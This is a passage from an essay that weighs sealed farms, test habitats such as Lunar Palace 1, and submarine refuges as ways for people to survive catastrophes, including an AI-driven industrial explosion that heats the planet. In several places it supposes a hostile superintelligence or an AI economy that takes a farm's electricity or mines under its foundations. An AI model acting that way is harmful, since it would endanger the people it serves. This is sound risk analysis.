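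Earlier trials had similar trouble balancing the air. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space*, from 2026, describes a 105-day trial in Lunar Palace 1 in which 69 square metres of plants could absorb all the carbon dioxide from one man and two women, but not from three men. *Physiological Acclimatization of the Liver to 180-Day Isolation* describes a 2016 trial in Shenzhen in which the operators let in outside air when oxygen fell below 19 per cent. This would not work if the outside air had become dangerous.

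Neither Biosphere 2 nor Lunar Palace 1 tested decades without resupply. Both ran beside working power grids, workshops and hospitals, and their crews could have left in an emergency. The crews did not have to make replacement pumps from scrap, raise children inside or run the cooling as their surroundings became hotter every year. NASA might have learned more from BIO-Plex, a Houston test habitat meant to produce its crew's food, air and water, but cancelled it in 2004 for lack of money, according to *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems*. The two trials make it plausible that a small crew could live this way for a year or two, and perhaps much longer with good stores, but there is little evidence beyond that.

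### Refuges that people expect to leave

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, finds few cases in which a well-stocked refuge would make the difference between recovery and extinction. The people inside would have to survive the catastrophe and have some advantage over survivors outside that let them help civilisation recover.

| Catastrophe | Would a refuge help? | Beckstead's reason |
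|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes, hurricanes | No | Too many people survive anyway |
| Runaway AI, alien invasion | Hardly | A powerful hostile force could destroy any survivors |
| Climate change, nearby supernovae | Hardly | The environment stays damaged for a very long time |
| Engineered pandemic, cobalt bomb | Conceivably | People inside might be the only survivors, though he doubts it |
| Nuclear winter, supervolcano, asteroid | Possibly | A secret refuge could protect its food from people who would fight over it or share it too widely |
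| Social collapse | Possibly | People, skills and supplies would be in one place |

Beckstead excludes runaway AI because it would be hostile. That reason does not apply to an AI economy that harmed people only through its side effects. Such an economy is more like the climate row of the table, where a refuge might protect people for a while but the environment would not recover in time for them to leave.

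The opposite case is the cobalt bomb, a hypothetical nuclear weapon that would spread radioactive cobalt-60 around the world. Cobalt-60's radioactivity halves every 5.26 years, so it would fall to a hundredth of its initial level after about 35 years. People in a refuge could in principle wait that long, because they would know that the danger was shrinking and roughly when they could leave. But Beckstead notes that existing government and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year's food. He also doubts that anyone could spread the cobalt evenly enough to kill everyone outside refuges.

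Even in a food crisis, a refuge would add almost nothing to the world's food supply. Beckstead suspects that testing ways to scale up food production quickly would do more good than building refuges. His reasoning supports work on resilient foods, at least for disasters that fade.

Turchin and Green (2017), in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, are more optimistic. They propose converting old nuclear submarines into refuges, since these already make their own oxygen and fresh water and use cold seawater to cool their reactors. They think a submarine could survive a temporary rise in surface temperatures to between 50 and 70°C by staying deep, though it might have to search for water cold enough to keep the reactor safe. The deep ocean would warm slowly, but it would eventually heat up too if the high surface temperatures lasted.

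Their main example is the American Ohio class, which has a crew of 155. Removing its 24 missiles would free 1,416 tonnes of capacity. If each person used 5 kilograms of food and other supplies a day, that would last

1,416,000/(155 × 5) ≈ 1,827 days, or five years.

A submarine may need an overhaul before its crew runs out of food. Turchin and Green mention that 600 grams of dry rice contain 2,100 kcal, so the same weight of rice alone could feed the crew for more than forty years, if it fitted and did not spoil. But they estimate that a submarine could last at most about five years without an overhaul in port. Seawater corrodes the hull, barnacles grow on it and machinery breaks down.

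The crew would wait, send out drones to look for safe ground, and then found a settlement with the seeds, tools and books they had brought. Turchin and Green say the project would "make sense only if some habitable land survives". They think refuges would be useless if the biosphere did not return to normal within 10 to 50 years, and that submarines could not help with disasters such as runaway global warming or a malicious superintelligence.

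Their most ambitious design, a giant submarine for 2,000 to 5,000 people, might stay independent of the surface for 10 to 100 years. The paper gives two figures for its cost, $20 billion and as much as $100 billion. They also imagine later submarines that carry frozen embryos for hundreds of years, but even these would preserve people for a return to land.

Robin Hanson, an economist whom Beckstead discusses, proposes stocking refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, because a hundred survivors could not run modern industry. That makes sense if there will be animals to hunt and soil to farm when the survivors come out. If conditions outside kept getting worse, those skills would be little use, and the refuge would need engineers who could keep it running permanently.

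### How much time and room sealing provides

Sealed farms can maintain the same growing conditions as the environment outside changes, as long as supplies keep coming and the site stays safe. Suppose ordinary farming became impossible somewhat above 3°C of warming, while sealed farms could operate up to 22°C. According to the earlier waste-heat table, sealed farms would last only about three years longer than ordinary ones if energy use kept doubling annually. If growth stopped at, say, 11°C of warming, they could go on producing food. Sealed farms would therefore be most useful if the industrial explosion ran into a limit, though people in much of the world would also have to live indoors.

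Holding on to the site could be harder than cooling it. A wall and a heat pump can protect crops from hot air, but not from a mine that expands into the foundations or a factory that takes the farm's electricity. The people inside might have to rely on the AI to refrain from doing either.

Sealed food production looks manageable for a small group. Lunar Palace 1 had 30 square metres of growing space per person. At the light levels its crew used, efficient lamps would need very roughly 4 to 5 kilowatts per person. A refuge for 5,000 people would need 15 hectares of growing space and 20 to 25 megawatts for the lamps, plus whatever it took to cool the refuge and supply the quarter of the diet that Lunar Palace 1 did not grow. A single small power station could supply that much power, and 5,000 people are enough to avoid extinction as the forecasting tournament defined it.

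For eight billion people, the same design would need 240,000 square kilometres of growing space, about the area of the United Kingdom, and roughly ten times the electricity the world now produces. If builders started with room for 5,000 people and doubled capacity every year, they would need almost 21 years to make room for everyone. An AI economy whose energy use doubled at the same pace could make the planet dangerously hot in about ten years.
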